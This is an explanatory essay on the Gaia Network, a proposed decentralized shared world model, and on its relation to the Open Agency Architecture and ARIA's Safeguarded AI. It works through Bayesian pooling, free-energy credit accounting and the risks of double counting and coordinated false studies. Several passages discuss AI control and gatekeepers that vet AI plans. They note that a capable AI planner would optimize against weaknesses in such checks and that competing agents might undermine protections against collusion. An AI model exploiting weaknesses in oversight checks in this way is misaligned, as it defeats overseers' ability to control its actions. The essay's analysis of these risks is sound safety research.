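# The Gaia Network: a decentralized shared world model as a route to the Open Agency Architecture

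## The proposal and the plan it set out to make practical

The Gaia Network is a proposal to link many independently owned computer models, each covering one piece of the world such as a farm or a power plant, into a shared model that people, organisations and AI systems could consult before they act. Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov set it out in two forum posts in December 2023 and January 2024. Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, works on software for farms and conservation projects. It built a small prototype in 2023, but the full network exists only as a design.

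Kaufmann and Leventov proposed Gaia as a practical way to reach the goals of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), an earlier plan by the software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Under OAA, AI systems would help build a detailed formal model of the world, and people would then check an AI's plans against that model before anyone carried them out.

### World models, priors and posteriors

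A world model predicts how some part of the world will behave, including under actions that nobody has taken yet. Most people have one for their own commute. Suppose a woman moves to a new town and takes the bus to work. The bus may be good, which means late one day in ten, or bad, which means late one day in two. She doesn't know which, so she gives each possibility a probability of 50%. This is her prior, the probability distribution she holds before she has any data.

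On the first morning the bus is late. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the bus is a bad one:

P(bad | late) = P(late | bad) × P(bad) / P(late) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83

The 0.3 in the denominator is the overall chance of a late bus under her prior. The result is her posterior, which becomes the prior for the next day. If the bus is late again, the probability of a bad bus rises to 0.96, and her forecast chance of a late bus on the third morning is about 48%, up from the original 30%. She can use the same model to evaluate options she has never tried, such as catching the earlier bus. A neighbour starting the same commute can use her posterior as his prior instead of spending two mornings learning the same thing. Gaia would systematically share what models have learned in this way, between millions of them.

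### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post of December 2022, started from a narrow question. He did not ask how to give an AI good values. He asked what AI system could help to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a catastrophe, without itself creating risks worse than the status quo.

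His answer keeps apart jobs that a single trained system usually does together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. He pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it, as a sign that such a separation need not cost performance. In more detail, the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. AI services ("modellers") write descriptive models of real-world data and grow them into one formal world model. Humans review the work much as programmers review code, and a version-control system tracks who has approved which piece and where reviewers disagree.
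2. Other AI services ("elicitors") help people to express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of them look for futures that satisfy everything people have asked for and that people would nonetheless hate, which shows where the request has gaps.
3. A learning algorithm searches for policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, that do well by these preferences. A verified simulator supplies it with pessimistic outcomes, and does so with formal guarantees.
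4. A bargaining program calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks a compromise that nobody could improve on for themselves without making someone else worse off. The stakeholders review it and decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to go ahead.
5. Only then does the policy run. It takes the broad decisions itself and delegates detailed work to narrower policies with short time limits.

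The plan depends on several assumptions. A model accurate enough to get humanity through the acute risk period must also be one that humans can understand. There must be a list of features of the future, also understandable to humans, such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety very likely. The proofs must also be feasible. For these, davidad hoped for a checker that AI could speed up but not corrupt, because the AI's suggestions would affect how much computation is needed but not whether the result is correct. He thought all of this plausible, and argued that if an assumption failed, the failure would be visible before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe.

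One commenter who tried to restate part of the plan listed some difficulties. Finding a policy that passes the test may be much the same task as building and aligning a general AI, and any system capable of finding one will be optimizing against whatever weaknesses the test has.

### What became of OAA

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the post calling it largely outdated. By then he had moved the work to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, as a programme called Safeguarded AI. He stopped using "OAA" as a proper name, though he still regarded the new programme as an open agency architecture.

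Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers", systems that estimate the risk of another system's planned action and step in if it is too high. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

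Rapid AI progress caused the other change. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the workflow needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have selected no team. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18m to its tools for formal modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available.

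As of late 2026, Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59m and is due to end in December 2027. Nora Ammann directs it and davidad is its technical adviser. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice advertises £2.5m to £3.5m per team for software with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. Smaller parts of the programme still study how to elicit people's preferences and bargain over them. Models of climate, epidemics and ecosystems, the applications closest to Gaia's, are planned for later.

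OAA's formal languages and proof tools have funding and staff, but neither the civilisation-wide model that davidad sketched in 2022 nor Gaia has been built. ARIA's loss of faith in a gatekeeper consensus supports one of Kaufmann and Leventov's worries, that a sound design could fail because of institutions. But it is not evidence that the institutions they propose would do better.

### Where Gaia came from

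Kaufmann and Leventov date the design work on Gaia to 2018, four years before davidad's post. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page, which Leventov helped edit, describes Gaia as related to OAA but not directly descended from it.

The Gaia Network grew out of research on collective intelligence. In 2021 Kaufmann, Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor published *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, which used simulated agents to study when individuals pursuing their own goals also perform well as a group. Active inference is a theory in which agents perceive, learn and act by minimizing a single quantity, free energy, which Gaia later adopted as its unit of account for knowledge. From 2022 Digital Gaia worked on decision support for agriculture and land use. Its motive was much wider than AI. Digital Gaia's *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* presents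 the network as a single answer to ecological damage, runaway technology and failures of coordination, and describes a future in which 600 million farms each have a node.

In April 2023 Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team described the architecture in a white paper. The network's nodes, which they named Ents, would each choose and combine models for its own part of the world, update them on data, and share the resulting beliefs with other nodes. A signed, append-only record of every computation would let others check a node's claims. The first generation of Ents only advised people, but the team thought later generations might manage resources and organisations themselves.

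The first forum post, of 20 December 2023, recast this as a route to safe AI. The second, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, followed on 18 January 2024. In it, Kaufmann, the main author, argued that Gaia had to prove useful elsewhere, beginning with science, before anyone could take it seriously as a safety measure.

### What the two plans share

In *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov (2023) endorse davidad's framing of the problem. The goal in that framing is to safely build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution), rather than to align an AI with everything humans value.

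In their design, as in his, people state what they want as conditions on the world, such as a river staying clean or a household being no poorer than before. The usual alternative in machine learning is a reward function, a formula that scores one system's behaviour. Two parties who share a world model can compare conditions on the world and bargain over them, which is much harder with two reward functions written for different machines. Kaufmann and Leventov describe this as no more than a prosaic engineering hypothesis about how coordination scales.

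### Many small loops instead of one large one

OAA and Gaia differ in how they connect modelling to action. OAA has, in effect, one loop for the whole of civilisation, running from model-building through planning, bargaining and review to action. Gaia has many small loops. Each Gaia agent looks after one target, such as a particular field, and holds the model of that field, the preferences of the people concerned with it, and whatever power it has to act or advise.

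Kaufmann and Leventov think this is more compact and therefore easier to engineer. Their more interesting argument is that it gives every model "epistemic skin in the game". If a model is used to manage a field, its errors show up within a season. A model far removed from any action can become inaccurate, or be exploited by someone who has learned to manipulate it, without anyone noticing for a long time.

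This is plausible for farm fields, where each harvest can correct the model. It is less plausible for the dangers OAA was meant to address, because a catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no chance to correct a model that underrated it. OAA also separates modelling from acting to allow for checking in between. An agent that revises its model and acts on the revision in the same cycle skips that check, unless another part of the network provides it.

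Much of the case for small loops is about institutions. Kaufmann and Leventov could not tell from davidad's plan who would train and deploy the many narrow policies, what legal standing the policies would have, at what level ordinary businesses would take over from them, or whether OAA implied a planned economy throughout. They also doubted that scientists and the public would contribute to the models without a reason to, and thought it implausible that the kind of collaboration that runs CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold and still work.

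They argued that Gaia could fit into the existing economy. What they call a decision engine, software that queries the network to compare possible actions, would do the job of a regulator. Financial regulators already tell banks to change how they model risk, and competition authorities break companies up. Contributors would join because they would earn rewards for good models and data.

Some of this is unfair to davidad, who had written a first sketch and had not covered the economics. Leventov inferred a great deal from that omission when he remarked in the comments that OAA "apparently" implies abolishing much of the current economic system. Gaia has an adoption problem too. When a reader asked what a developer would gain from the network over building the same tool alone, Leventov answered that joining would bring little or no advantage while the network had few models. He expected separate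 start-ups to grow first and to want a common protocol only once trading information across fields became valuable. That path is believable, but it is slow given that the people behind the plan worry about running out of time.

Kaufmann and Leventov concede that Gaia's reliance on markets may also add a risk relative to OAA. Open competition to build better Gaia agents creates pressure to turn them into general AIs, and these might undermine the network's protections against collusion.

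### How much formality

OAA cannot verify anything until its model, preferences and constraints are in strict mathematical form. Gaia requires only that each agent's model support approximate Bayesian inference, and even that requirement could be loosened to admit a broader family of models if necessary. The proposal places Gaia on a spectrum between OAA at one end and biology and the real economy, which nobody has ever formally specified, at the other.

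The main reason is time. Software for approximate Bayesian inference already exists, so groups in different industries could begin immediately, whereas OAA might still be unfinished when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, had proposed a roadmap for a collaborative OAA prototype, but in Kaufmann and Leventov's view it reduced the up-front demands only a little. They also distrust premature formality, because a proof about an oversimplified model creates false certainty. They think even a rough network would improve on present practice, in which risk analyses are scattered across agencies and companies that barely exchange information.

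In return, Gaia gives up the formal guarantee. A successful OAA check would be a proof, covering every case the model allows, that a plan keeps the chance of harm below some bound. A query to Gaia would return an estimate, which might be very good, but the inference could still miss some cases, and a capable AI searching for plans that score well is likely to find them. OAA's proof would protect against such a planner, but only relative to the formal model and specification. It would not cover features of reality that the model leaves out, so both plans depend on an accurate world model.

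This fits poorly with the first post's stated aim of showing that Gaia will converge on a system that meets all the OAA requirements. The authors answer that Gaia could become as strict as OAA "in the limit", if the mathematics matures and people agree to use it. If so, the hard part of OAA still has to be done, and the claim that Gaia could serve as a safety gatekeeper in the meantime has to rest on estimates.

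### The dispute over infra-Bayesianism

The mathematics that OAA calls for includes infra-Bayesianism, a version of Bayesian reasoning for worlds that no single hypothesis fits. From it, davidad mainly uses the credal set. The bus passenger gave a bad bus a probability of exactly 50%, though she had no good grounds for the figure. With a credal set, she would instead hold a range, such as 20% to 80%. Her chance of a late bus tomorrow then lies between 18% and 42%, and if she would lose her job for being late, she plans for 42%.

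OAA would do the same with whole world models. A plan passes only if it is safe under every model in the set. The hope is that if a plan has a hidden harm, at least one model will reveal it. The set must be broad enough for that but narrow enough that some useful plan can still pass. The commenter who restated the plan saw that much of it depended on this step, and reported that davidad agreed a small worked example should be possible. The idea has outlasted the OAA name, and Ammann's thesis still calls for a framework that can represent both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

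In the first post, Kaufmann and Leventov said that infra-Bayesian methods might prove critical for reasoning about risk across combined models. They proposed starting with ordinary Bayesian tools and switching to infra-Bayesian ones when the software was ready. If it never was, they thought a Gaia Network that used only Bayesian tools would still be better than none.

Kaufmann himself, though, considered infra-Bayesianism a red herring. He thought ordinary Bayesian methods were enough, provided that agents also reason about which model to use and take proper account of context. On this approach, the passenger would add hypotheses about roadworks, school holidays and the driver, and weigh them against the data, rather than widen her range.

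That works for explanations she has thought of. But as a footnote in the first post points out, an agent whose model excludes the truth from the outset gives it a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The post relies on higher-level models to detect when a lower one is too rigid, which helps only if some model in the network gives the truth a nonzero probability.

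## How the network would work

A Gaia agent consists of a model and a context. The context describes, in machine-readable form, what the model is about, which data streams feed it, which controls it can operate, and how these connect to the model's variables. A model can be about something concrete, such as a particular square of farmland, or something abstract, such as all farms.

Agents would communicate through the Gaia protocol, a set of operations for publishing and finding models, sending updates and asking what would happen under a given plan. *Gaia Network* compares it to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. Unlike HTTP, which carries any content, the Gaia protocol would admit only agents that have a context and a model that supports approximate Bayesian inference. Agents would not have to agree, so several models of the same field could coexist, and users would pick whichever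 predicted best for them.

In the 2023 prototype, agents updated models of land and shared the results, but Digital Gaia did not fully implement the economics or the methods for judging whom to trust.

### The maize study

Kaufmann's *Primer* follows a plant geneticist who has tested a new strain of maize. Her toy data set has eight harvests from four fields, half of them planted with the new strain. She writes a hierarchical model whose lowest level describes local facts, such as the yield of one field in one season given the soil and the rain. Higher levels describe general quantities (parameters), such as the strain's average yield across all locations and the expected gain from the gene-editing technique used to create it. Priors on these parameters shape the model's predictions for each field, and the harvest data then update the parameter estimates.

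She wants a vague prior for the hypothesis she is testing, so that she doesn't assume her conclusion. For everything else, such as the effect of rainfall, she wants priors based on what earlier studies found. At present, she has to get these by reading papers and copying numbers out of tables.

With Gaia, she would add a few lines of code that bind each parameter to an entry in a shared ontology, a catalogue of defined quantities. When she ran the model, it would fetch the published posteriors for each entry, pool them to form her prior, and then update on her harvests as usual. Publishing the study would share her new posteriors, but not her harvest data, with other studies that use the same entries and with higher-level models, such as a forecast of global food security.

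Binding is easy to get wrong. The *Primer*'s own pseudocode binds the yield gain to an ontology entry for percentage improvement, but adds it to the ordinary yield as an absolute amount. Ordinary yields in the toy data average about 16, so a pooled gain of 10% should add 1.6, but the code would add 10.

Where studies deliberately define things differently, contributors would publish "lens" models that translate between the definitions. A lens that converts percentage gains to absolute gains would need an estimate of the ordinary yield. Because that estimate is uncertain, the translated gain should have a wider uncertainty range than the original. Kaufmann proposes making the lens a separate model so that it can account for the information lost in translation.

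Restricted versions of this sharing already work. *BFI* (Pazira, 2026) presents software for medical and other research centres that cannot combine their records. Each centre fits the same kind of regression and sends a server only its parameter estimates and their curvature, a measure of how precisely the data determine them. The server combines these to approximate the result of analysing all the data together. Gaia would have to work without a central server or a model that everyone had agreed on in advance.

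### Pooling

Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. A study in Iowa puts the yield gain at 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A study in Kenya puts it at 16%, with a standard deviation of 4. A standard way to pool them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Iowa's precision is 0.25 and Kenya's is 0.0625, so Iowa counts four times as much:

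pooled mean = (10 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.0625) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 11.2

pooled variance = 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 3.2

The geneticist then runs a trial on one farm and finds a gain of 14%, with a standard error of 4. Adding the trial's precision in the same way gives a posterior mean of about 11.7 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, less than half the uncertainty she would have had from her trial alone.

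This assumes that the true gain is the same in all three places. If it isn't, 1.6 understates the uncertainty. The 2023 white paper by Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team therefore calls for partial pooling, in which every farm has its own gain and the network estimates both the average gain and how much it varies between farms. The more the gains vary, the less the other farms' data affect each farm's estimate.

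Each node would also choose how much weight to give each study. One node might halve the precision of the Kenyan study because it came from an unknown publisher, and its pooled mean would then be 10.7 instead of 11.2. Nodes could base these weights on the credit others had given a study, a web of trust between publishers, or checks of the code and data.

The design therefore allows two nodes that have seen the same studies to hold different pooled values. Each study has its own update chain, an append-only sequence of posteriors. A blockchain, by contrast, is designed to keep all its participants in agreement about one global record. Kaufmann expects nodes to settle on similar weights over time, but whether they will is part of the larger question of whether pooling converges on the truth.

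### Counting the same evidence twice

This loop can count the same data twice unless the protocol prevents it. The geneticist's posterior already contains the Iowa and Kenya studies, because she used them as her prior. Suppose another node pools her posterior with those two studies as if all three were independent. It gets a mean of 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, but the evidence justifies a mean of 11.7 with a standard deviation of 1.6. If this keeps happening, the nodes become more certain without any new data.

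Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, produced this effect with simulated active-inference agents searching for an object. Two agents began with a slight belief that it was in one of two places and could not gather evidence about its real location, but they still became more confident after exchanging posteriors. In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in one location. Each eventually went there and did not see the object, but the beliefs it received from the others outweighed its own observation.

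Both problems went away when the agents shared likelihoods, which reflect only their observations and not their prior beliefs. Across all starting positions, however, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors. The flaw in sharing posteriors seems to matter most when agents start with the same mistaken belief.

An exact correction exists for some models. In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) prove that robots with a common prior can recover the posterior they would have reached by pooling all their data if each sends only the evidence it has added since the last exchange. The proof covers a family of distributions that includes the bell curves used here, and requires the robots' data to be independent once the true state of the world is fixed. In the maize example,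 the geneticist would send 14 with a standard error of 4.

Gaia could adopt this rule. Kaufmann mentions that a scientist can switch off a binding to isolate what her own data contribute, and the update chains would preserve much of the history needed to subtract a prior. But an optional switch is not enough, because a single node that doesn't use it can pass double-counted evidence to many others.

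The same subtraction also weakens the privacy claim, because anyone who knows the pooled prior can remove it from the geneticist's posterior and recover her result exactly. This reveals only a summary if her result comes from thousands of harvests, but it reveals the data itself if it comes from a single trial.

### What a piece of information is worth

Gaia needs some way to measure how much each contribution helped. It uses variational free energy (VFE):

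F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x,o)]

Here x is the true yield gain, which the agent cannot observe directly, and o is the trial result. The model's joint probability for the two, p(x,o), is the prior p(x) times the likelihood p(o|x). The agent's current belief about the gain is q(x), and E_q is an average over that belief.

The term −ln p(x,o) is high when the agent believes in gains that are improbable under the prior or fit the trial data badly. The term ln q(x) is high when the belief is concentrated on a narrow range, so it penalises unwarranted certainty. F is low when the belief fits the prior and the data and is no narrower than they justify.

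*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains why variational free energy (F) is useful. F is lowest when the approximate distribution q is the exact Bayesian posterior, and software can reduce F without knowing that posterior beforehand. At the minimum, F = −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the model assigned to the actual result before it was observed, so F then measures how surprising the data were.

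In the example, the pooled prior predicts a trial result of about 11.2 with a variance of 19.2, of which 3.2 comes from the prior and 16 from the trial's error. For a result of 14, F is 2.60. Without the network, the farm might have used a vague prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, and F would have been 4.17. The difference, about 1.57 nats, is the free energy reduction the farm gained from the pooled prior. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A reduction of this size means the pooled prior gave the actual result a probability density almost five times as high as the vague prior did.

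If the trial had instead found a gain of 30%, the pooled prior would have given this result a far lower probability than the vague prior did, and its value would have been about −6.6 nats.

The negative value shows that, for this one result, the farm would have predicted better with the vague prior. It does not show why. The published studies may be biased or overconfident, a lens may contain a unit error, or the farm's scales may be broken. The farm's soil may also suit the new strain unusually well, in which case the studies and the trial are both right and the model's assumption of a common gain is wrong. The posterior moves to 14.3 and its standard deviation stays at 1.6, so someone who saw only the posterior could not tell that the pooled value was 11.2 and the trial result was 30.

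An unfinished draft that the project's members wrote for one another suggests several responses. A simple node could ignore outliers. A better one would estimate each source's reliability and give less weight to those that kept failing, but retain rejected models in case later data supported them. Estimating reliability takes repeated observations, because a farm with broken scales that judged from a single conflict would give less weight to two good studies.

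### From beliefs to plans

VFE scores beliefs about data that have already arrived. To compare plans, an agent uses expected free energy (EFE), which Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, write in two parts:

EFE = −E[ln p̃(o)] − information gain

Plans with lower scores are better. The preference prior p̃(o) gives high probability to the outcomes the stakeholders want, so the first part of the score is large if a plan will probably lead to outcomes they dislike. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

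Suppose a farmer's preference prior gives 90% to a good harvest and 10% to a poor one. The old strain produces a good harvest 70% of the time, and the farmer would learn nothing by growing it again. Its EFE is 0.76. The new strain has a 90% chance of a good harvest if it suits the soil and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and the farmer considers both cases equally likely. Its overall chance of a good harvest is therefore only 65%, which makes the first part of its EFE worse, at 0.87. But the harvest would also provide 0.15 nats of information about whether the strain suits the soil, which lowers the EFE to 0.73, so the agent recommends the new strain.

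Accepting worse odds in order to learn something may be sensible on a farm, but it calls for caution in a system that guards against catastrophes. For this reason, Walters and colleagues, who use EFE as a risk metric, also offer a version that penalises information gain.

Seeking information gain also leads to duplicated work when many agents share a belief. Wu and colleagues found that robots with the same beliefs all went to investigate the same unknown, each counting the full value of resolving it. Correcting the pooled beliefs afterwards did not help. The robots had to commit to plans one at a time, each taking account of what the robots before it were expected to learn. Without similar coordination, a thousand Gaia farms might all run the same trial.

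The working draft would let agents revise their preference priors, on the grounds that some preferences lead to a lower EFE when pursued. But an agent can also lower its EFE by preferring the outcomes it already expects. If the farmer's preference prior changed to 70% good harvests and 30% poor ones, the old strain's EFE would fall from 0.76 to 0.61 with no change in the harvest. According to the draft, published active-inference models keep preferences fixed and offer little guidance on how to revise them.

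### Turning value into prices

Every node would keep a private ledger recording the source of each piece of information and how much that information reduced the node's free energy. Nodes that also plan would record how much it improved the expected free energy (EFE) of their best plan. The working draft sketches a market built on these ledgers.

A buyer would pay up to the value it expects, given its current beliefs, from one more data point of a certain kind from a certain source. The seller would set a minimum price to cover its data and computing costs, or ask for nothing if it wanted to provide a public good. The two would agree on a price in between. The seller would then deliver the data, and a shared ledger would credit the seller in a unit called FERN. If the data later proved worth less than the price, the buyer would lower its estimate of that seller's reliability and offer less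 next time.

Under this scheme, prices fall as the network's estimates become more precise. A trial with a standard error of 4 has an expected information gain of about 1.63 nats for a farm with the vague prior, but about 0.09 nats for a farm that already has the pooled prior. This is a reasonable measure of what the buyer learns, but it also means that replications would sell for very little, even though they are how participants would discover that the network's accepted values are wrong.

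The order in which the studies arrive also affects how much credit each one gets. If the farm receives the Iowa study before the Kenyan one, the Iowa study gets 1.35 of the 1.57 nats and the Kenyan study gets 0.22. In the reverse order, the Kenyan study gets 1.46 and the Iowa study gets 0.11. The white paper mentions Shapley values, which average a contributor's added value over all possible orders. They would give the Iowa study 0.73 and the Kenyan study 0.84. The Kenyan study gets slightly more, although it is less precise, because its estimate happened to be closer to this farm's result.

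A fair division of credit may still be a poor way to set prices. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, analysed a market in which sellers report their own costs of sharing data. They showed that sellers have a reason to misreport those costs if they are paid by Shapley value or by how much worse the buyer would do without their data. Auction theory offers payment rules that reward honest reporting, but a Gaia market would have to build them in. Haggling between a buyer's willingness to pay and a seller's minimum offer doesn't reward honesty, because both sides gain by misstating their limits.

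A nat measures the same amount of surprise in every field, but a nat about maize might be trivial while one about the power grid might prevent a blackout. Kaufmann suggests scaling the figures for each field of research and, later, letting nodes agree on local exchange rates. He compares free energy reduction to money, which people value only for what it buys, but money already has prices and the network would still have to find them. Expected free energy (EFE) helps by including preferences, but an agent with a sharper preference prior registers more nats for the same loss, so agents could exaggerate their stakes.

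*Gaia Network* acknowledges that moving from accounting to automatic price discovery and trading needs more work, including on fungibility (whether one unit can replace another). It leaves this work to a later paper.

### Why active inference

Active inference appealed to Kaufmann and Leventov because it could measure uncertainty, risk and realised loss in one unit. A later paper, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), gives this some support. It shows that adding suitable priors to a model turns planning by EFE into a minimization of VFE, plus a cost for changing beliefs. Learning and planning can then use the same mathematics.

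*Gaia Network* allows that agents could use other kinds of model, such as energy-based models. An energy-based model gives each possible state of affairs a score, called its energy, which is lower for more plausible states and need not correspond to a probability. One example is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns its own compressed description of the world and makes predictions within it. Agents using such models could still report how much new information had lowered the energy.

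Probabilities have to add up to 1, which gives energies a common scale. Without this requirement, a developer could double the reported reduction by doubling every score, even though the model would rank all the possibilities exactly as before.

The working draft discusses why Gaia should not use JEPA or any other decision-making network, but questions several standard reasons. According to the draft, Bayesian models probably don't make an agent's final decisions much easier to interpret, and other methods probably have caught up, or will, in learning from few examples and handling unfamiliar data. The draft gives most weight to the argument that separate variables with agreed meanings help agents coordinate, because agents can write contracts and constraints about them. If an agent blends soil health, profit and forecasts into one internal representation, others can't hold it to a limit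 on soil loss. Shared variables would also make it easier to reuse parts of a model.

Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, prove that a JEPA's training objective can be a valid VFE, depending on which term stops the model from describing every input in the same way. Under the paper's assumptions, the objective is exactly a VFE if that term is SIGReg, which pushes the internal descriptions towards a standard bell-curve distribution. VICReg, a common alternative, does not guarantee this. A JEPA agent might therefore be able to keep accounts in nats, but its internal variables would still have no agreed meanings, so the coordination argument holds.

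### Who gets the credit

In the maize example, credit has to be traced across one step, between two studies and one farm. In a full network, a soil measurement might improve a crop model, which improves a food forecast, which changes an investment. Someone has to work out how much the measurement contributed to the final benefit.

Gaia would do this by message passing, in which each agent exchanges summaries only with its neighbours. *Gaia Network* lists as an open question whether this is enough for agents to assign credit well and learn better models at every level. Agents might instead end up with trapped priors, beliefs so strong that contrary evidence no longer shifts them, like the four simulated agents that kept searching for an object where it wasn't. If so, the network would need a richer mechanism for tracing influence.

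According to the working draft, credit assignment may also be difficult, because updates can spread through the network from several directions at once. When an agent's free energy falls, it may be unclear which message caused the fall. The draft says credit assignment would probably be even harder with models other than active inference, perhaps prohibitively so. An unsigned passage calls it "quite certain" that trading FERN will not produce good credit assignment by itself, and says each field will probably need its own complicated engineering.

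## The theoretical argument: would the shared model become accurate and make AI safer?

Kaufmann and Leventov argue in *Gaia Network* that the network's contents would converge on the truth as it grew, and would stay reliable even if people tried to corrupt them. Good credit assignment alone would not guarantee this. They call their argument heuristic and say that extensive indirect evidence supports it, but they were still working to obtain direct evidence.

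### Two parts that lean on each other

The first part assumes that agents can filter out or ignore bad contributions. For example, an agent takes the network's current estimate of maize yields as its prior, updates on its own harvests and publishes the posterior. The next agent starts from a slightly better prior. Over time, further observations and experiments correct every error that matters. Kaufmann and Leventov set aside errors that no observation could correct, because they consider these irrelevant to Gaia's purposes.

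The second part assumes that the network already holds true knowledge. Its records are append-only, so a false model cannot overwrite a good one. Agents can review the history, give more weight to high-quality models and give less to the rest, which makes it increasingly hard for publishers of bad models to have any effect. Kaufmann and Leventov compare this to open-source software and to an immune system that grows stronger with exposure. A more accurate network is also easier to filter and more valuable to use, which attracts more contributors.

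Each part takes the other's conclusion as its premise. Such circularity need not be a flaw, since a currency also has value only because people expect others to accept it, but it can also entrench errors. If most published studies of some quantity are false, a node that gives outliers less weight will discount the accurate ones. So the argument works only if each field starts out mostly right, and a field with few contributors could easily start out wrong.

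The two authors were also preparing a "top-down" argument, which is roughly that agents that depend on one another gain by sharing what they know, so sharing should gradually increase until its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If that is right, it is a reason to expect the network to grow, but it has little bearing on whether the network's contents would be true.

### When every available model is wrong

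Small invented cases are enough to test each part, though Kaufmann and Leventov do not work through any. The bus passenger in the earlier example considered only two possibilities, a good bus that is late one day in ten and a bad bus that is late one day in two. Suppose the bus is really late three days in ten. After 100 mornings, 30 of them late, she will be 99.9% sure that the bus is late half the time. After another 100 mornings with 30 late, she will put the odds in favor of the bad bus at more than a million to one.

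*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives the general result. When the truth lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates on the available distributions closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much more surprising the data are, on average, under a distribution than under the truth. For the passenger, the divergence is 0.08 nats a morning for the bad bus and 0.15 for the good bus, so the posterior concentrates on the bad bus. The stated uncertainty can be wrong as well. According to *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), the posterior variance of a misspecified model no longer matches the best that an estimator could achieve.

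Gaia has a good answer to the bus problem. Suppose the passenger's neighbour publishes a model that allows any rate of lateness from 0 to 100%. After the same 100 mornings, his estimate is about 30%, and his model has accounted for the data better than hers by 6.7 nats. If her node compares models as the design intends, she will switch to his.

This answer holds only if someone publishes the better model and the data can distinguish it from the other model. Two models of a dam may agree about every ordinary year and disagree about a once-a-century flood. Data from ordinary years then leave the models' relative weights where the priors set them, so if the priors favor the wrong model, observation cannot correct the error before the flood. This problem matters for a network meant to prevent catastrophes.

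A related problem is that no evidence can revise a belief whose probability is fixed at zero or one. Kaufmann and Leventov concede that modellers routinely build in such beliefs by choosing too rigid a structure. The second part of their argument also fails for these beliefs, because agents can undo an update only if it left some probability on the alternatives.

### Old evidence returning as new

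Double counting also threatens the first part of the argument. Suppose study A estimates a yield gain of 10%, with a variance of 4. Node B adopts A's result as its prior, adds no data and republishes it. A third node that treats the two reports as independent adds their precisions, 1/4 + 1/4, and gets a variance of 2. If ten nodes republished A's result as B did, the variance would fall to 0.36.

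A farm whose own trial has a standard error of 4 should give that trial 20% of the weight when combining it with A's result. With the false variance of 0.36, the farm would give it only about 2%. The mistake would also be slow to show up in the accounts. If the true gain is 12%, the farm loses only about 0.01 nats per trial on average from the overconfident prior, which is far too little for one farm to notice.

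Two standard methods prevent this. Nodes can send only the evidence they have added, as the robots in the study by Wu and colleagues did. Or, if nobody knows how much the reports have in common, the receiver can give them weights that add up to 1, a method engineers call covariance intersection. With equal weights, A and B yield a precision of 0.5/4 + 0.5/4 = 1/4, so the variance stays at 4. However, two independent studies would also get a variance of 4, when together they justify 2.

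Neither Gaia post specifies such a rule. Kaufmann describes the studies' update chains as "effectively independent", but that assumption fails here. The closest he comes to a remedy is the optional switch for turning off a binding.

### Coordinated falsehoods

According to the second part of the argument, even a conspiracy to publish bad models and rate them highly would "merely add noise" to the network. Noise averages out, so if ten junk studies scatter evenly around the true value, they don't shift the pooled mean.

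People who lie for a purpose lie in the same direction. Suppose ten honest studies find a gain of 10%, each with a variance of 4, so the pooled mean has a standard deviation of 0.63. A seed company then publishes ten invented studies that report a gain of 20% with the same variance. The pooled mean rises to 15% and its standard deviation falls to 0.45, so the network now gives a wrong estimate with less uncertainty.

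Append-only records help here because a node can subtract the ten false studies and recover exactly the old mean and variance. But the false studies have to be identified first, and subtracting them doesn't undo what people did in the meantime based on the 15% figure.

Robust statistics can reduce the damage before anybody identifies the culprit. The median of ten honest studies and nine false ones stays among the honest values, but two more false studies would move it to 20%. Researchers use medians and similar rules in federated learning, where many devices train one model without handing over their data. These rules generally need most participants to be honest and the honest ones to be similar, and Gaia could not count on either condition. Farms differ for legitimate reasons, so a filter strict enough to catch a careful liar would also exclude an honest farm with unusual soil.

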